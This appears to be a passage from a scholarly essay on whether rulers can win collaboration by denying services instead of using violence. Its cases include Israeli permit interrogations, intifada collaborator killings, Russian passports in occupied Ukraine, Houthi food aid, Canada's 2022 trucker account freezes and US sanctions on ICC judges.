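The first intifada, a Palestinian uprising against Israeli rule in the West Bank and Gaza Strip, shows how dangerous it can be to accept rewards for collaborating. When it began in December 1987, Israel had spent twenty years recruiting collaborators, partly by making permits conditional on their help. The fullest account of what happened to them is Be'er and Abdel-Jawad's *Collaborators in the Occupied Territories* (1994), a report for the Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem. They estimate that Israel had recruited tens of thousands of Palestinians since 1967.

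Before the uprising, many collaborators hardly hid what they did. Some charged neighbours large sums for help getting permits. One man told B'Tselem that power, status and easy money had attracted him, and that he liked getting through army roadblocks without trouble. When he gave the interview, he was living in Jaffa, inside Israel.

During the uprising, the police and courts in the territories collapsed, and armed cells linked to Palestinian organisations began punishing suspected collaborators. By the end of November 1993, the Israeli army had counted 942 Palestinians killed by other Palestinians on suspicion of collaboration, while the Associated Press counted 771. B'Tselem gave no total of its own because witnesses and relatives were often unwilling to talk. Newspapers have since credited it with a figure of more than 900 nonetheless, including the Los Angeles Times in *Amid deadly strikes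 by Israel, Palestinians kill one of their own* (2023).

Most of the dead had probably never worked for Israel. According to Israel's Defence Ministry, 35 to 40 percent were government employees or had some other connection with the Israeli administration. The Palestinian organisations defined collaboration much more broadly than we do here. It could include sitting on a village council, paying taxes to Israel or opening a shop during a strike. The cells also killed drug dealers and women they suspected of prostitution, sometimes because they thought such people were easy to blackmail into informing. Other victims died because of mistaken identity, business rivalries or personal quarrels. A commander of one cell admitted to B'Tselem that some of the killers had acted from personal motives.

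Still, the campaign was selective enough to give suspects a chance to avoid attack. In 1988, neighbourhood committees were sending suspects up to three written warnings before anyone attacked them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arab Infighting Evident as Uprising Drags On*. Suspects who were working for Israel could stop when warned, but those who were falsely accused had a harder time because they had no collaboration to end.

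Israel usually gave exposed informers a weapon or other protection, and it also gave protection to others whose ties to the authorities put them at risk. It also had soldiers on the spot, but soldiers can be present without having enough control to keep a rival out. In *A Theory of Irregular War I*, Kalyvas describes parts of the German-occupied Soviet Union where garrisons had nominal control but partisans still carried out reprisals at night. Arming collaborators also caused problems, because they often used violence against other Palestinians, sometimes for personal reasons, which made people hate them more.

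If an occupying army could not protect many of the people it had rewarded, an office that only issued permits would have been even less able to protect them. Permits were still valuable during the uprising, but getting one, or helping a neighbour get one, could now lead to a person being suspected of collaborating.

The killings did not necessarily end informing. The Christian Science Monitor's *Palestinian Hit Squads Exact Heavy Toll From Collaborators* reported that by the spring of 1992, when the army had counted 617 killings, its spokesman Moshe Fogel claimed that nothing had hurt its ability to gather intelligence. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the army also thought that the overwhelming majority of the victims were not collaborators. If so, most of its informers may have been safer than the total suggests.

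The Defence Ministry's percentages imply that about 330 to 380 of the 942 victims the army counted had some connection with the administration. If 20,000 such people lived in the territories during the uprising, a little under 2 percent of them were killed in six years. If there were only 5,000, about 7 percent were. Both totals are guesses, but the difference matters because a 5 percent risk of death was enough to make the bank's threat useless in the earlier example with a violent rival. The risk must have been much higher for anyone the cells had already identified.

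### When cooperators can do without protection

Those who think denial can replace violence could reply that many cooperators don't need protection. The landlords in Nairobi and the PRI's voters didn't, and neither do most people whose cooperation governments want in peacetime.

The reply also holds in the parts of a country at war that the rival can't reach, but soldiers are usually what keeps the rival out. A bank in a quiet capital may seem to get cooperation without force while depending on an army fifty miles away. A place is evidence that denial works without armed backing only if it is safe for some other reason, such as a border the rival won't cross or a rival that has decided not to kill civilians.

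Secrecy could protect cooperators even where the rival is strong, because rebels can't punish an informer they don't know about. Kalyvas reports that by 1983 Afghanistan's communist government had 1,300 agents inside insurgent units and another 714 in underground political organisations, where its soldiers could hardly have protected them. Fogel's claim about Israeli intelligence, if true, also supports this. Online work might be safer still. Someone who has moved abroad can translate documents or identify faces in a video without going near the rebels, though they may be able to find his parents.

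An informer who reports regularly risks exposure each time. If each tip carries a 2 percent chance of exposure, he has about a one-in-three chance of getting caught by the twentieth. The tips may also give him away once somebody acts on them. If only four people knew that a shopkeeper was paying the rebels, and the bank freezes the shopkeeper's account the next day, the rebels have a short list of suspects. The bank could wait a few months before freezing the account, but the shopkeeper could go on paying them in the meantime.

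Many kinds of collaboration can't be kept secret. A side that wants to run a town needs policemen, clerks and council members, and their neighbours know what they do for a living. During the intifada, Palestinian organisations ordered policemen and employees of Israel's administration to resign, and treated officials who refused as collaborators. Secrecy could not have protected those officials. The need for such visible collaborators seriously limits what an unarmed actor could achieve, since a few hidden informers can't collect taxes or staff a court.

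Secrecy also works less well when the rival kills on suspicion. The rebels may shoot an informer's neighbour by mistake and leave the informer alive. If this happens often, refusing to inform no longer protects people, and by Kalyvas's reasoning the rebels' threat should deter fewer people from informing. But frightened people may also avoid anything that could look like cooperation, such as visiting a permit office or keeping an account at the wrong bank. The provider would then lose customers, and it can't threaten to cut off people who have already stopped using its services.

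A side that relies on denying services could offer to move an informer somewhere safe, which takes money and papers but not necessarily soldiers. That might be enough to persuade a man who has one valuable thing to tell. But once he has left the village, he can't report who comes through it next week, and his neighbours will probably guess why he went.

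## Access traded for cooperation under armed rule

Until 1991, Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza could enter Israel more or less freely under a general permit issued in 1972. Israel then began requiring a separate permit for each person. According to Physicians for Human Rights-Israel's *Behind Closed Doors* (2006), the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, could veto any application. An agency that decides applications one at a time can ask each applicant to cooperate in return for a permit.

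Russia has used passports in a similar way in occupied Ukraine, as the Houthi movement has used food in Yemen. All three rulers had soldiers present, so none of these cases shows the effect of denial alone. The cases do offer some evidence on whether people actively helped or merely obeyed, and on how much force the rulers needed to enforce the denial.

### Patients at the Gaza crossing

Gaza's hospitals lacked many treatments, so doctors sent patients to Israel, the West Bank, Jordan or Egypt. In June 2007, Hamas seized power in Gaza and the Rafah crossing into Egypt closed. From mid-July, Israel allowed only patients and their escorts to leave, through the Erez crossing. These patients risked losing treatment they needed if Israel refused them exit, and they were almost the only Gazans whom Israeli officers still met face to face.

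*Holding Health to Ransom* (Yaron, 2008), a study for Physicians for Human Rights-Israel, describes what happened to some of them. A patient would hear that his permit was ready and go to Erez on the day of his appointment. Soldiers took the permit back and told him to wait. Men in civilian clothes then led him through underground corridors to a Shin Bet interrogator, who asked about life in Gaza and about his relatives, friends and neighbours. In some cases, the interrogator asked the patient to become a regular informer or offered him money.

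Gaza patients were asked to spy in return for treatment, which is collaboration in the strict sense. The penalty for refusing could be severe, because the patients had cancer, heart disease, failing eyesight or badly broken legs. IRIN's *Gaza patients asked to spy to get treatment* (2008) reports 32 sworn statements in twelve months, and Yaron prints eleven testimonies.

Three of these patients refused to cooperate and went home untreated. A 26-year-old with pancreatic cancer turned down money and told the interrogator he would rather die in Gaza than collaborate under pressure. A man with gunshot wounds gave false answers about a relative in an armed group and later declined a second interview. A journalist who needed urgent eye surgery offered to arrange a meeting after he returned from the operation, but the interrogator wanted his agreement first.

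Other patients also went home untreated, even though they gave some information. A member of the Palestinian security forces named three people when the interrogator asked about an armed group. A student named the Hamas members he knew and a relative in another faction. The interrogators may have already known these names, or thought the men were holding something back. But patients have less reason to talk if others have talked and still been refused treatment.

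People who refused to cooperate were not always denied a permit, either. An interrogator told a man with lymphoma that the cancer would spread to his brain as long as he didn't help. The man replied that this was his fate. Soldiers eventually gave him his permit, but by then he had missed his scan, and the radioactive material prepared for it had decayed.

The Shin Bet also used the appointments to make arrests. Yaron describes three patients who came to Erez expecting a permit or an interview and ended up in Israeli prisons. The brother of a man with a malignant brain tumour falsely told Physicians for Human Rights-Israel that the patient had died, because he feared the patient would be arrested at the crossing or would inform on his relatives. A provider that also makes arrests may scare away the people it hopes to recruit.

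We can't tell from the testimonies how many patients agreed to inform. Most testimonies reached the organisation because Israel had turned the patient back. A patient who agreed and was treated had nothing to complain about, and had good reason to keep quiet in a place where people kill suspected collaborators. The 32 complaints could therefore have come from 40 requests or from 1,000.

The Shin Bet denied the practice. In a reply that Yaron prints, it said it never made a permit depend on any information except reliable information about the applicant's medical condition, and that the questioning assessed how dangerous each applicant was. As examples, it cited two women who got permits on false medical grounds in 2007 and planned a double suicide bombing, and another woman whom soldiers had caught at Erez wearing an explosive belt. Israel's High Court took note of the denial and did not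 rule on the practice.

The danger was evidently real, and questions about a patient's brothers might help to assess it. Asking him to phone in reports after his return seems less likely to help. The patients' accounts are also fairly similar, although the same organisation collected all of them.

The permit statistics don't show how many patients were denied exit after refusing to inform. According to Yaron, the share of patients refused exit rose from 10 percent in the first half of 2007 to 35 percent in the first half of 2008. The army replied that more people were leaving Gaza for treatment, 15,148 in 2007 compared with 9,520 in 2006. Both claims can be true, because the number of patients referred through Erez grew sharply after Rafah closed.

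The interviews continued. *Israel is accused of "blackmailing" patients from Gaza Strip* (Traubmann, 2012) reports that Israel summoned 533 patients for interviews between May 2009 and April 2011, and detained 12 patients or escorts at the crossings. A senior Israeli official again denied any policy of blackmail.

Patients who were denied access to treatment could sometimes get it by appealing. In 2005, a Shin Bet officer offered a heart patient from the Tulkarem area medical treatment and an Israeli identity card if he would turn in his two wanted brothers. He refused, and the officer promised that he would never get his treatment. Physicians for Human Rights-Israel took up the case, and a month later the patient crossed the border. The group reports that it resolved the vast majority of such complaints that year. A patient who knew this could partly discount the officer's threat, though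 a month's delay is dangerous for a heart patient.

### Permits to work

Far more people needed permits for work than for hospital treatment. IRIN quotes a member of Physicians for Human Rights-Israel as saying that workers from Gaza were the main target of such interrogations until Israel stopped admitting them.

The fullest account of the work permits comes from Yael Berda, who represented about 200 Palestinians seeking permits between 2005 and 2007. For her book *Living Emergency*, she also interviewed 80 people whom Israel had classified as security threats, or their relatives. In *The "Permit Regime"*, Berda (2020) argues that recruiting informers became one of the permit system's main purposes.

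In Berda's account, the Israeli army withdrew from Palestinian cities after the Oslo Accords of 1993, which created a Palestinian government with limited powers. The Shin Bet then found it harder to run agents there. From 2002, permits were scarce and security checks were strict, so the Shin Bet could approach people who needed a permit to earn a living. Berda concludes that it recruited thousands of informers this way and came to know more about Palestinian life than it had before the army left.

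If Berda is right, control over access produced active collaboration in places where soldiers no longer stayed. This is about the best evidence in any of these cases that denying services can replace selective violence. It also goes against Kalyvas's expectation that people stop informing when a garrison leaves. But the army still controlled the roads around the cities and the crossings into Israel, and it could still arrest people. Berda also describes the information as low-grade. Reporting who attended a meeting is less risky for the informer, and less useful to the army, than reporting where a bomb is hidden.

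The number of informers is uncertain. Berda writes of thousands, but *Israel's Permit Regime Isn't about Security, It's about Segregation*, an interview reposted by Transcend, quotes her as saying there were 40,000 at any given moment. Nobody outside the Shin Bet could check either figure, and the lower one is safer to use. In a statement to the Associated Press, the Shin Bet denied having a hidden agenda. Berda's evidence also underrepresents people who had made a deal with the Shin Bet, since they were unlikely to need a lawyer. The patients' testimonies have much the same gap.

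Losing a permit was expensive. Mahdi al-Jamal, an electrician who lost his in 2017, told the Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem that he had earned about 250 shekels a day in an Israeli settlement. The only work he found afterwards, in a quarry, paid 100 shekels a day, 60 percent less, and he quit after 12 days. A construction worker who made 500 shekels a day said he had paid his employer 2,000 a month for the permit, or four days' wages.

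But people who lost permits often didn't know why. According to Berda, the Shin Bet classified more than 200,000 West Bank residents as security threats between October 2000 and 2005. The police added another 60,000, and the two lists together equalled about a quarter of the adult male population. The criteria were secret. People were commonly listed because an informer had named them, which gave anyone with a grudge the same opportunity to settle it that Kalyvas found in Greek villages.

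Issa, a construction worker from near Hebron, spent nineteen months trying to get his permit back. Berda, one of his lawyers, writes that Issa first learned that the police had barred him over cases of entering Israel without a permit. When they closed those cases, he found that the Shin Bet had barred him as well. He swore that he had never harmed Israel's security, wondered whether a family feud was to blame, and apologised in writing for whatever he had done. The Shin Bet never explained the ban, but lifted it after Berda petitioned the Supreme Court. By then Issa had lost more than 100,000 shekels in wages.

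An unexplained ban is better suited to recruitment than to deterrence, because someone who doesn't know what he did wrong can't stop doing it. Issa waited outside the Shin Bet's office for three days hoping to talk to somebody, and others in his position met an officer who offered them a deal. The Shin Bet could therefore ban people who had done nothing and offer to return their permits in exchange for cooperation. Unlike punishment for defection, this exchange works on anyone who needs to travel.

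Berda writes that people who accepted the deal risked their own lives and their families', while those who refused could lose any chance of earning a living. According to The Electronic Intifada (2017), a magazine that campaigns for the Palestinian cause, a person who received a permit after being denied one could also come under suspicion of collaborating.

### When everyone loses the permit

Israel has also revoked people's work permits for what others did. In August 2017, Isma'il Abu 'Aram stabbed a supermarket worker in the Israeli town of Yavne. About 30,000 people in and around his home town of Yatta share his surname. The day after the stabbing, Israel revoked the work permits of more than 1,000 of them, at first for ten days. In December, it revoked them again until further notice.

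B'Tselem found the same pattern in two other places. After a man from Beit Surik killed three Israeli guards in September 2017, about 150 villagers with his surname lost their permits. In March 2018, a driver from Barta'ah a-Sharqiyah killed two soldiers, and Israel revoked almost 100 permits in a village of 5,000 where nearly everyone has the same surname. B'Tselem says Israel did not claim any of these workers had been involved, and that most were not related to the attacker.

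This is the service-denial equivalent of indiscriminate violence. A gardener from Beit Surik lost his permit because of his name, so he could not have kept it by behaving differently. Israel may have hoped that families would restrain their own members, but hardly anyone can monitor 30,000 people. Israel has continued to suspend workers as a group. The Jerusalem Post's *Ban on Palestinian workers in Israeli West Bank communities lifted, IDF says* reports that in July 2026 the army banned Palestinian workers from Israeli settlements after an attack and later lifted the ban.

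The largest revocation followed the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. Published totals range from about 130,000 to 250,000 people, mainly because they count different things. The Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics' *A Sharp Deterioration in Palestinian Labor Conditions* (2026) counts about 127,000 West Bank workers with official permits before the war. *Palestine's Disposable Laborers* (Arafeh, 2023) reports around 18,500 workers from Gaza, whose permits Israel revoked on 10 October. The two figures total about 145,000, close to the 150,000 cancelled permits reported in *How the West Bank barrier became a perilous obstacle to work* (Tello, 2026).

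The higher totals include people who worked without permits. The statistics bureau counts 172,000 West Bank workers before the war, with and without permits. Adding workers from Gaza gives about 190,000, roughly the "almost 200,000" in *The situation of workers of the occupied Arab territories* (2026), a report by the ILO, the UN's labour agency. The survey data don't support the estimate of a quarter of a million that a union leader gives in The Intercept's *Israel Revoked Palestinians' Work Permits*.

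Only about 14,000 workers still have permits. The statistics bureau found 51,000 West Bank residents working in Israel and the settlements at the end of 2025, while the ILO estimates 44,000. So between 30,000 and 37,000 work without permits, and some people told the ILO the number might be as high as 40,000.

Before the war, 127,000 people in the West Bank had permits that the Shin Bet could threaten to take away. About a tenth as many have them now. The Shin Bet could still promise permits to the rest, but Israeli authorities told the ILO that they had issued no new ones since the previous year. Mass denial may serve other purposes, such as keeping possible attackers out, but it leaves the authorities little they can withdraw or offer to get individuals to cooperate.

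Trading access for cooperation had a different weakness in Gaza. Arafeh describes the permits that Israel issued there from 2021 as part of a policy to keep the territory calm by improving living conditions. Hamas attacked Israel anyway. Its leaders presumably didn't depend on jobs on Israeli building sites, and the 18,500 workers who did could not stop them.

### Russian passports in occupied Ukraine

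After claiming to annex four Ukrainian regions in 2022, Russia made an easier demand, pressing people living under its occupation there to become Russian citizens. Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab described in *Forced Passportization in Russia-Occupied Areas of Ukraine* (2023) how residents without a Russian passport risked losing medical care, social benefits and jobs. Owners have also needed Russian documents to register their homes, and the occupation authorities can seize homes that they class as ownerless.

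The penalties went beyond denial of services. Under an April 2023 decree, Russia could deport residents who had not taken Russian citizenship by July 2024, since they would then count as foreigners. Another decree, in March 2025, required Ukrainians without legal status to regularise their position or leave by 10 September that year.

Most people seem to have given in. In March 2025, Russia's interior minister said the authorities had issued about 3.5 million passports in the four regions. This figure comes from the occupier, and it doesn't separate people who wanted a passport from people who needed one to get insulin. It still suggests that a ruler can get a very large number of people to comply when daily life depends on one document.

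Taking a passport isn't collaboration as defined here. It gives Russia no information, and because everyone needs one, it is little evidence of anyone's loyalty. It can lead to something closer to collaboration, since male citizens are liable for military service and Russia has drafted men in territory it occupies. But a man who reports for duty to avoid prison is responding to force. The threat of deportation also makes it unclear why people took passports. A pensioner who applied in 2024 may have feared losing her pension or her freedom, and the total doesn't show which mattered more.

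### Food aid and recruits in Yemen

The Houthis, who have ruled Yemen's capital since 2014, reportedly asked for much more. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen, which monitors sanctions for the Security Council, documented nine cases in a report published in January 2022. In these cases, the Houthis provided or refused humanitarian aid depending on whether a family's children took part in the fighting, or whether a teacher taught the Houthi curriculum.

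Sending a son to the front is collaboration, and he may die there. According to the same report, nearly 2,000 children whom the Houthis had recruited died in battle between January 2020 and May 2021. The penalty for refusing may also be deadly for a family that has no other food. The threat falls on the whole household, so parents have to weigh one child's safety against their other children's hunger.

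These nine cases show that some Houthi officials traded access for cooperation, but they are too few to show how common this was. They also mix families with teachers, and rewards with refusals. The Houthis also recruited children in other ways, including through courses that taught their ideology, so we can't tell how many of the dead went to war because of food. Families who handed over a child for a ration may be reluctant to tell a foreign investigator about it.

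Much of the food belonged to foreign donors, which made the Houthis' position less secure than Israel's or Russia's. The UN's World Food Programme suspended part of its aid in the capital in 2019 because food was being diverted. In December 2023, it paused general food distribution in Houthi-held areas, saying it lacked money and had not agreed with the authorities on who should receive the food. A ruler who relies on goods supplied by others can lose them, leaving him with as little to withhold as Israel had after it cancelled the work permits.

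### Guarding what is denied

The evidence for compliance is much stronger than the evidence for collaboration. Millions of people took Russian passports, but the only evidence that people informed or fought in return for access is Berda's research and a handful of documented cases in Yemen. This may be because collaboration is rarer, but passports are also much easier to count than informers.

The Israeli permits more clearly depended on armed guards. A permit to enter Israel is worth something only if people can't enter without one. When Issa could no longer support his family, he entered where Israel had not yet built its separation wall and looked for work as a day labourer. A border patrol later caught him at another gap, held him for a few hours and let him go.

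An interrogator at Erez could threaten a patient with the loss of his treatment only as long as Gaza's border with Egypt was shut. In late 2007, Physicians for Human Rights-Israel went to court for eleven Gazans who needed treatment elsewhere. Yaron notes in a footnote that three of them went to Egypt for treatment after the border wall at Rafah was breached in January 2008.

The barrier around the West Bank is now more complete, and guards shoot at people trying to cross it. According to UN figures in the ILO report, 17 Palestinians died and 262 were injured trying to cross between October 2023 and early 2026. The Palestinian Workers' Union, quoted by The Intercept, counts 44 dead, including workers who fell from the wall or died while police were chasing them. One of them, Arafat Qaddous, had paid 600 shekels for the use of a ladder and rope and a ride to a job. More than 30,000 people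 without permits still work on the other side.

Cancelling a permit is a penalty partly because these guards make it dangerous to cross without one. If everyone could cross safely, people who lost their permits could still work on the other side of the barrier, so cancellation would deter nobody.

Israel has also made employers help enforce its permit rules. Issa's contractor still wanted him, but was wary of a 5,000-shekel fine and possible criminal charges for hiring a worker without a permit. A government can therefore keep people out of jobs with fewer soldiers, though it needs inspectors to find offenders and police to make employers pay. It can't always count on private groups to help. When the army asked Physicians for Human Rights-Israel to tell patients to come for interrogation, the group's staff refused, and the army said it would close those patients' files. The group later decided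 to tell patients what the questioning involved and let them choose whether to go.

Pensions are easier to withhold than entry to a country. Russia can deny someone a pension without soldiers by not paying it, and a clinic can turn a patient away if its staff are willing. But Russia mainly needed soldiers to drive out the Ukrainian state, which had provided pensions and medical care without requiring a Russian passport. People needed the passport because that alternative was gone.

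Food needs more guarding than a pension, since hungry people can break into a warehouse. An unarmed group in the Houthis' position would have needed some way to protect the stores and to persuade aid agencies to accept its list of families. The agencies would have had little reason to accept the list if the group couldn't stop them from distributing the food themselves.

Someone who denies services can use guards to stop people from taking what he has refused them and to keep out anyone else who might supply it. A bank that freezes an account doesn't need guards to stop the customer from taking the money, because the balance is an entry in the bank's records. It still needs some way to keep out other suppliers.

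## Account freezes where the target can turn elsewhere

Canada froze protesters' bank accounts in February 2022, and since 2025 the United States has cut judges in The Hague off from American companies. Neither government could keep other suppliers out, whereas Russia did so in the places it occupied by driving out the Ukrainian state. Canada had police at the protests, but the United States had no forces policing the judges, so their case is one of the better tests of denial without armed backing.

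### The truckers' accounts

In January 2022, truckers and other opponents of Canada's Covid-19 rules drove to Ottawa and parked around Parliament. On 14 February, with about 500 vehicles downtown and the police outnumbered, the government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time. The next day it ordered banks, insurers and other financial companies to stop serving anyone who took part in a banned assembly, directly or indirectly. The government read the order as applying to people only while they were taking part, so they could end the penalty by leaving the protest.

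The federal police, the RCMP, gave the banks information on about 57 people and organisations. The banks then froze about 257 accounts, according to the Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). Finance officials told a parliamentary inquiry that about 280 accounts, cards and credit lines were frozen, worth $8 million in total, according to the Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency's *Review of the Exercise of Powers and the Performance of Duties* (2024). One payment processor held $3.8 million of that, so the others averaged about $15,000 each.

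The list covered "influencers" in the protest and the owners or drivers of vehicles who would not leave, according to the RCMP's *Statement on the freezing of financial accounts* (2022). It did not include donors. Some names came from criminal investigations by the local and provincial police, and some entries were little more than a licence plate. None of this required informers, because the trucks were parked in plain view outside Parliament.

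The order also required banks to look for participants among their own customers but gave no method for doing so. The police suggested following the news and social media, advice that the Federal Court of Appeal later called "troubling in the extreme". The banks froze only four or five accounts that were not on the police list. They faced no penalty for ignoring the list, so they had less reason to block customers they were unsure about than Russian banks would have under the partial-match proposal.

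Protesters began to leave Ottawa after the freezes started. Ministers, officials and police chiefs told the Special Joint Committee that the financial measures had driven many protesters out. But the police began making arrests on 17 February, only two days after the order, and by 21 February they had arrested 196 people and removed 115 vehicles.

A trucker who drove home on 16 February may have feared for his savings, but he may also have seen that the police were about to clear the street, or worried about the new penalty of up to five years in prison. The emergency rules also let the police close off the city centre, compel towing companies to help and bring in officers from other provinces without swearing them in. Ottawa's acting police chief, Steve Bell, said the power to keep people out of downtown was the most important.

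Three border blockades in Ontario ended before the order on bank accounts existed, which gives some idea of what police could do without freezes. Police cleared protesters from the Ambassador Bridge, Canada's busiest crossing, on 13 February, after a court injunction. Traffic was moving at the other two crossings by the next day. No blockade seems to have ended because of freezes alone.

Nobody seems to have compared drivers on the police list with similar drivers who were not listed to see who left first, which would be necessary to isolate the effect of the freezes. Jessica Davis, a specialist in terrorist financing, pointed out soon after the protest that officials had offered little evidence for their claims. In *Convoy Finance*, Davis (2022) suggested looking for statements or social media posts by protesters who had left because of the freezes. She thought the effect was "likely minimal",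 given how briefly the measures were in force.

The freezes' short duration may matter less than she implies, because protesters didn't know in advance how long a freeze would last. A protester with a mortgage payment due had to allow for weeks or months. Still, the police named 57 people and organisations in a crowd of thousands, so most protesters were unlikely to lose their accounts even if they stayed, although few could have known this.

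Banks began unfreezing accounts on 21 February and had finished by 24 February, except for any that a court had ordered them to hold. One customer got an account back early by showing the bank proof of having left Ottawa. Being able to reverse the freeze clearly helped in this case, but the customer only had to leave. Nobody asked the protesters to inform on one another, so the freezes produced compliance at most.

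Protesters had also found another source of money before the emergency. The fundraising site GoFundMe collected just over $10 million for them, then removed the campaign on 4 February and refunded the donors. Supporters moved to a rival site, GiveSendGo, which took in about $13 million. By mid-March, GiveSendGo had refunded most of that money instead of passing it to the truckers.

Edward Cornell and Vincent Gircys, who were among those whose accounts were frozen, went to court on the day the emergency ended. In January 2024, the Federal Court ruled that the government had acted unreasonably in declaring the emergency, and in January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal agreed. The appeal judges objected to the sharing of customers' financial information without a warrant or any way to challenge it. They did not think the freezes themselves breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable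 search and seizure, because it covers privacy and not the use of property. In October 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the case, with written arguments due well into 2027.

A protester who expected to win in court would have had less reason to fear the freeze, but the first ruling came almost two years later, so the courts offered hardly any protection to someone deciding that week whether to move his truck.

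### Activists who went public

Governments and banks have since used freezes against much smaller groups. In August 2026, Indonesia's Bank Mandiri froze the account of a protest coordinator. *Freezing of protester's bank account draws flak* (Hanung and Tasyarani, 2026) reports that civil groups objected to the timing and feared that banking powers were being used against the right to protest. The freeze therefore drew more attention to the protest, regardless of its effect on the coordinator's own plans.

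On 10 September 2026, the personal accounts of two Malaysian activists and the accounts of their two organisations were frozen under a law against money laundering. Amir Hariri Abd Hadi runs MANDIRI, a youth organisation. Chew Chuan Yang is its finance director and also heads HAYAT, which campaigns against the death penalty. Front Line Defenders' *Bank accounts of HRDs Amir Hariri Abd Hadi and Chew Chuan Yang* reports that nobody had told either man the reason or called him in for questioning.

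The freeze followed months of public accusations that MANDIRI took foreign money. Amir had answered by suing a government official for defamation. When he found on 3 September that he could not leave the country, he publicly demanded an explanation. After the freeze, MANDIRI demanded that the authorities justify and lift it. The freeze made it harder for the two organisations to pay their staff, so it may have reduced their work even though it didn't silence their leaders.

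These men had good reasons to go public, because they had lawyers and allies abroad and nobody had told them how to get their money back. A protester in Ottawa, by contrast, could unfreeze his account by driving home. We are also likely to hear mostly about activists who object, since one who quietly gives up after a freeze is unlikely to ask a human rights organisation to publicise his case. We therefore can't infer from a few well-known protests how often freezes produce silence.

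Iran combined freezes with far more severe punishments in 2026. According to Euronews' *Iran seizes assets of 240 dissidents and journalists* (2026), the judiciary froze 182 accounts in a crackdown that included more than 6,000 arrests. Iran had executed at least 532 people since January, 29 of them in connection with the protests. If an Iranian journalist stopped writing after his account was frozen, fear of execution might well have been the reason.

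### Judges without bank cards

In November 2024, the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over alleged war crimes in Gaza. President Donald Trump responded in February 2025 with an order that allowed sanctions on the court's officials. The United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor first, then four judges in June. JURIST's *Netherlands dispatch* (2025) reports that it sanctioned four more officials on 20 August, including the judges Kimberly Prost and Nicolas Guillou and the two deputy prosecutors. It sanctioned two more judges in December, bringing the total to at least eleven officials by the end of the year.

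US sanctions bar an official from entering the United States and freeze any assets the official has there. But Agence Europe's *Sanctioned by US, ICC judge Nicolas Guillou warns* reports that Guillou told journalists the main measure was a ban on Americans and American companies doing business with him. Because of this ban, someone who lives in the Netherlands and owns nothing in the United States can still lose a great deal.

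*Life under sanctions* reports that Judge Beti Hohler told members of the European Parliament she had lost her Apple ID and her iCloud, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal accounts. *ICC judge urges EU to block US sanctions* reports that Guillou's bank cancelled his Visa card because Visa is American. heise online's *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA* adds that companies immediately cancelled his Expedia bookings. He compared his life to the 1990s, before most people used the internet.

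European companies made the penalty larger. Verfassungsblog (2025) explains that a European bank may close a sanctioned person's account even though the sanctions don't bind it, because it fears losing its American business. NPWJ, a campaign group for international justice, says banks around the world do this routinely. This supports the earlier inference that banks will block too many people when wrongly serving a customer is riskier for them than wrongly refusing one. A government can therefore sometimes cut off its target's alternatives without using soldiers, as long as the other suppliers need its market.

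The judges could replace some of what they had lost. A European can still buy from local shops, book a hotel by phone and, if his bank keeps his account open, pay by bank transfer. The court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product. Payment cards are harder to replace, since international systems handled two-thirds of card transactions in the euro area in the first half of 2024. Guillou thought the worst losses were services for which Europe had no alternative. He asked the European Union to use its blocking statute, a law that forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions, but the European Commission did not activate it.

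The sanctions do not seem to have changed the judges' rulings. In May 2025, Israel asked a panel of three judges to withdraw the arrest warrants. The panel refused in July, about six weeks after Washington had sanctioned Hohler and one other member. Washington sanctioned the third member, Guillou, in August. In December, the court's appeal judges rejected another Israeli challenge by a majority. The United States cited that vote when it sanctioned two of the judges three days later.

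This is fairly strong evidence that losing these services was not enough to make the judges give in, but judges are unusual targets. They have salaries, public honour and colleagues in the same position. Their rulings are also public, so a judge who suddenly reversed himself would look as though he had sold his vote, whereas a villager can stop feeding rebels without telling anybody why.

Sanctions might also affect the International Criminal Court in ways that don't appear in its rulings. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that six senior officials had left the court because they were worried about sanctions, though leaving is not the same as helping the government that imposed them. A prosecutor might also delay a new case, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the reason was fear or lack of evidence.

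### How often targeted sanctions work

The ICC officials are only one case. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of researchers, has studied UN sanctions more systematically. *Targeted Sanctions* (Biersteker, Eckert and Tourinho 2016) presents its data on 63 episodes, each a period in which the UN kept much the same sanctions on the same target for the same purposes.

The researchers distinguish between sanctions meant to coerce a target into changing its behaviour, to constrain it by making its activities harder or more expensive, and to signal disapproval of what it has done. They scored each purpose separately on how far the UN had achieved it and how much the sanctions had contributed. An episode counted as effective only if it scored at least 4 out of 5 on the outcome and the sanctions had at least reinforced other measures that brought that outcome about.

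By this standard, sanctions succeeded in coercing their targets about 10 percent of the time, and in constraining or signalling a little over a quarter of the time. This is about what we would expect if denial were better at weakening opponents than at recruiting them.

The 10 percent might overstate the effect of denial alone, because other pressures nearly always accompanied UN sanctions, including negotiations, peacekeepers and sometimes military force, and an episode could count as a success if sanctions had only helped. It might also understate the effect, because a government that gives in to a threat of sanctions never enters the data. The game by Kikuta and colleagues implies the same problem for violence, since a threat that works perfectly leaves no punishments to count.

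We also cannot use the figure to predict how an individual will react. One episode may cover a government, a rebel army and dozens of named people. If three of those people quietly changed sides while the war went on, the episode would probably still count as a failure to coerce.

### Taking defectors off the list

A government that wants individuals to change sides can offer to lift the sanctions on those who do. The clearest example comes from Venezuela. In February 2019, the US Treasury sanctioned five officials, including General Manuel Cristopher Figuera, who ran the intelligence service SEBIN. On 30 April, he joined a failed uprising against President Nicolás Maduro and then fled the country. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on him on 7 May, and Vice President Mike Pence held this up as an example to others.

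Helping to overthrow one's own president is collaboration in the full sense. The Americans delivered the promised reward within a week, even though the uprising had failed. In the Iraqi model, a village gets its services only if the government wins, whereas a sanctions office can deliver its reward whoever wins, which makes its offer easier to believe.

Hardly anyone followed him. None of the other four officials sanctioned that day publicly broke with Maduro. John Bolton, the US national security adviser, had said that the defence minister, the head of the Supreme Court and the commander of the presidential guard had promised to join the uprising. All three were under American sanctions, and they all stayed with Maduro. He kept power until January 2026, when American forces captured him.

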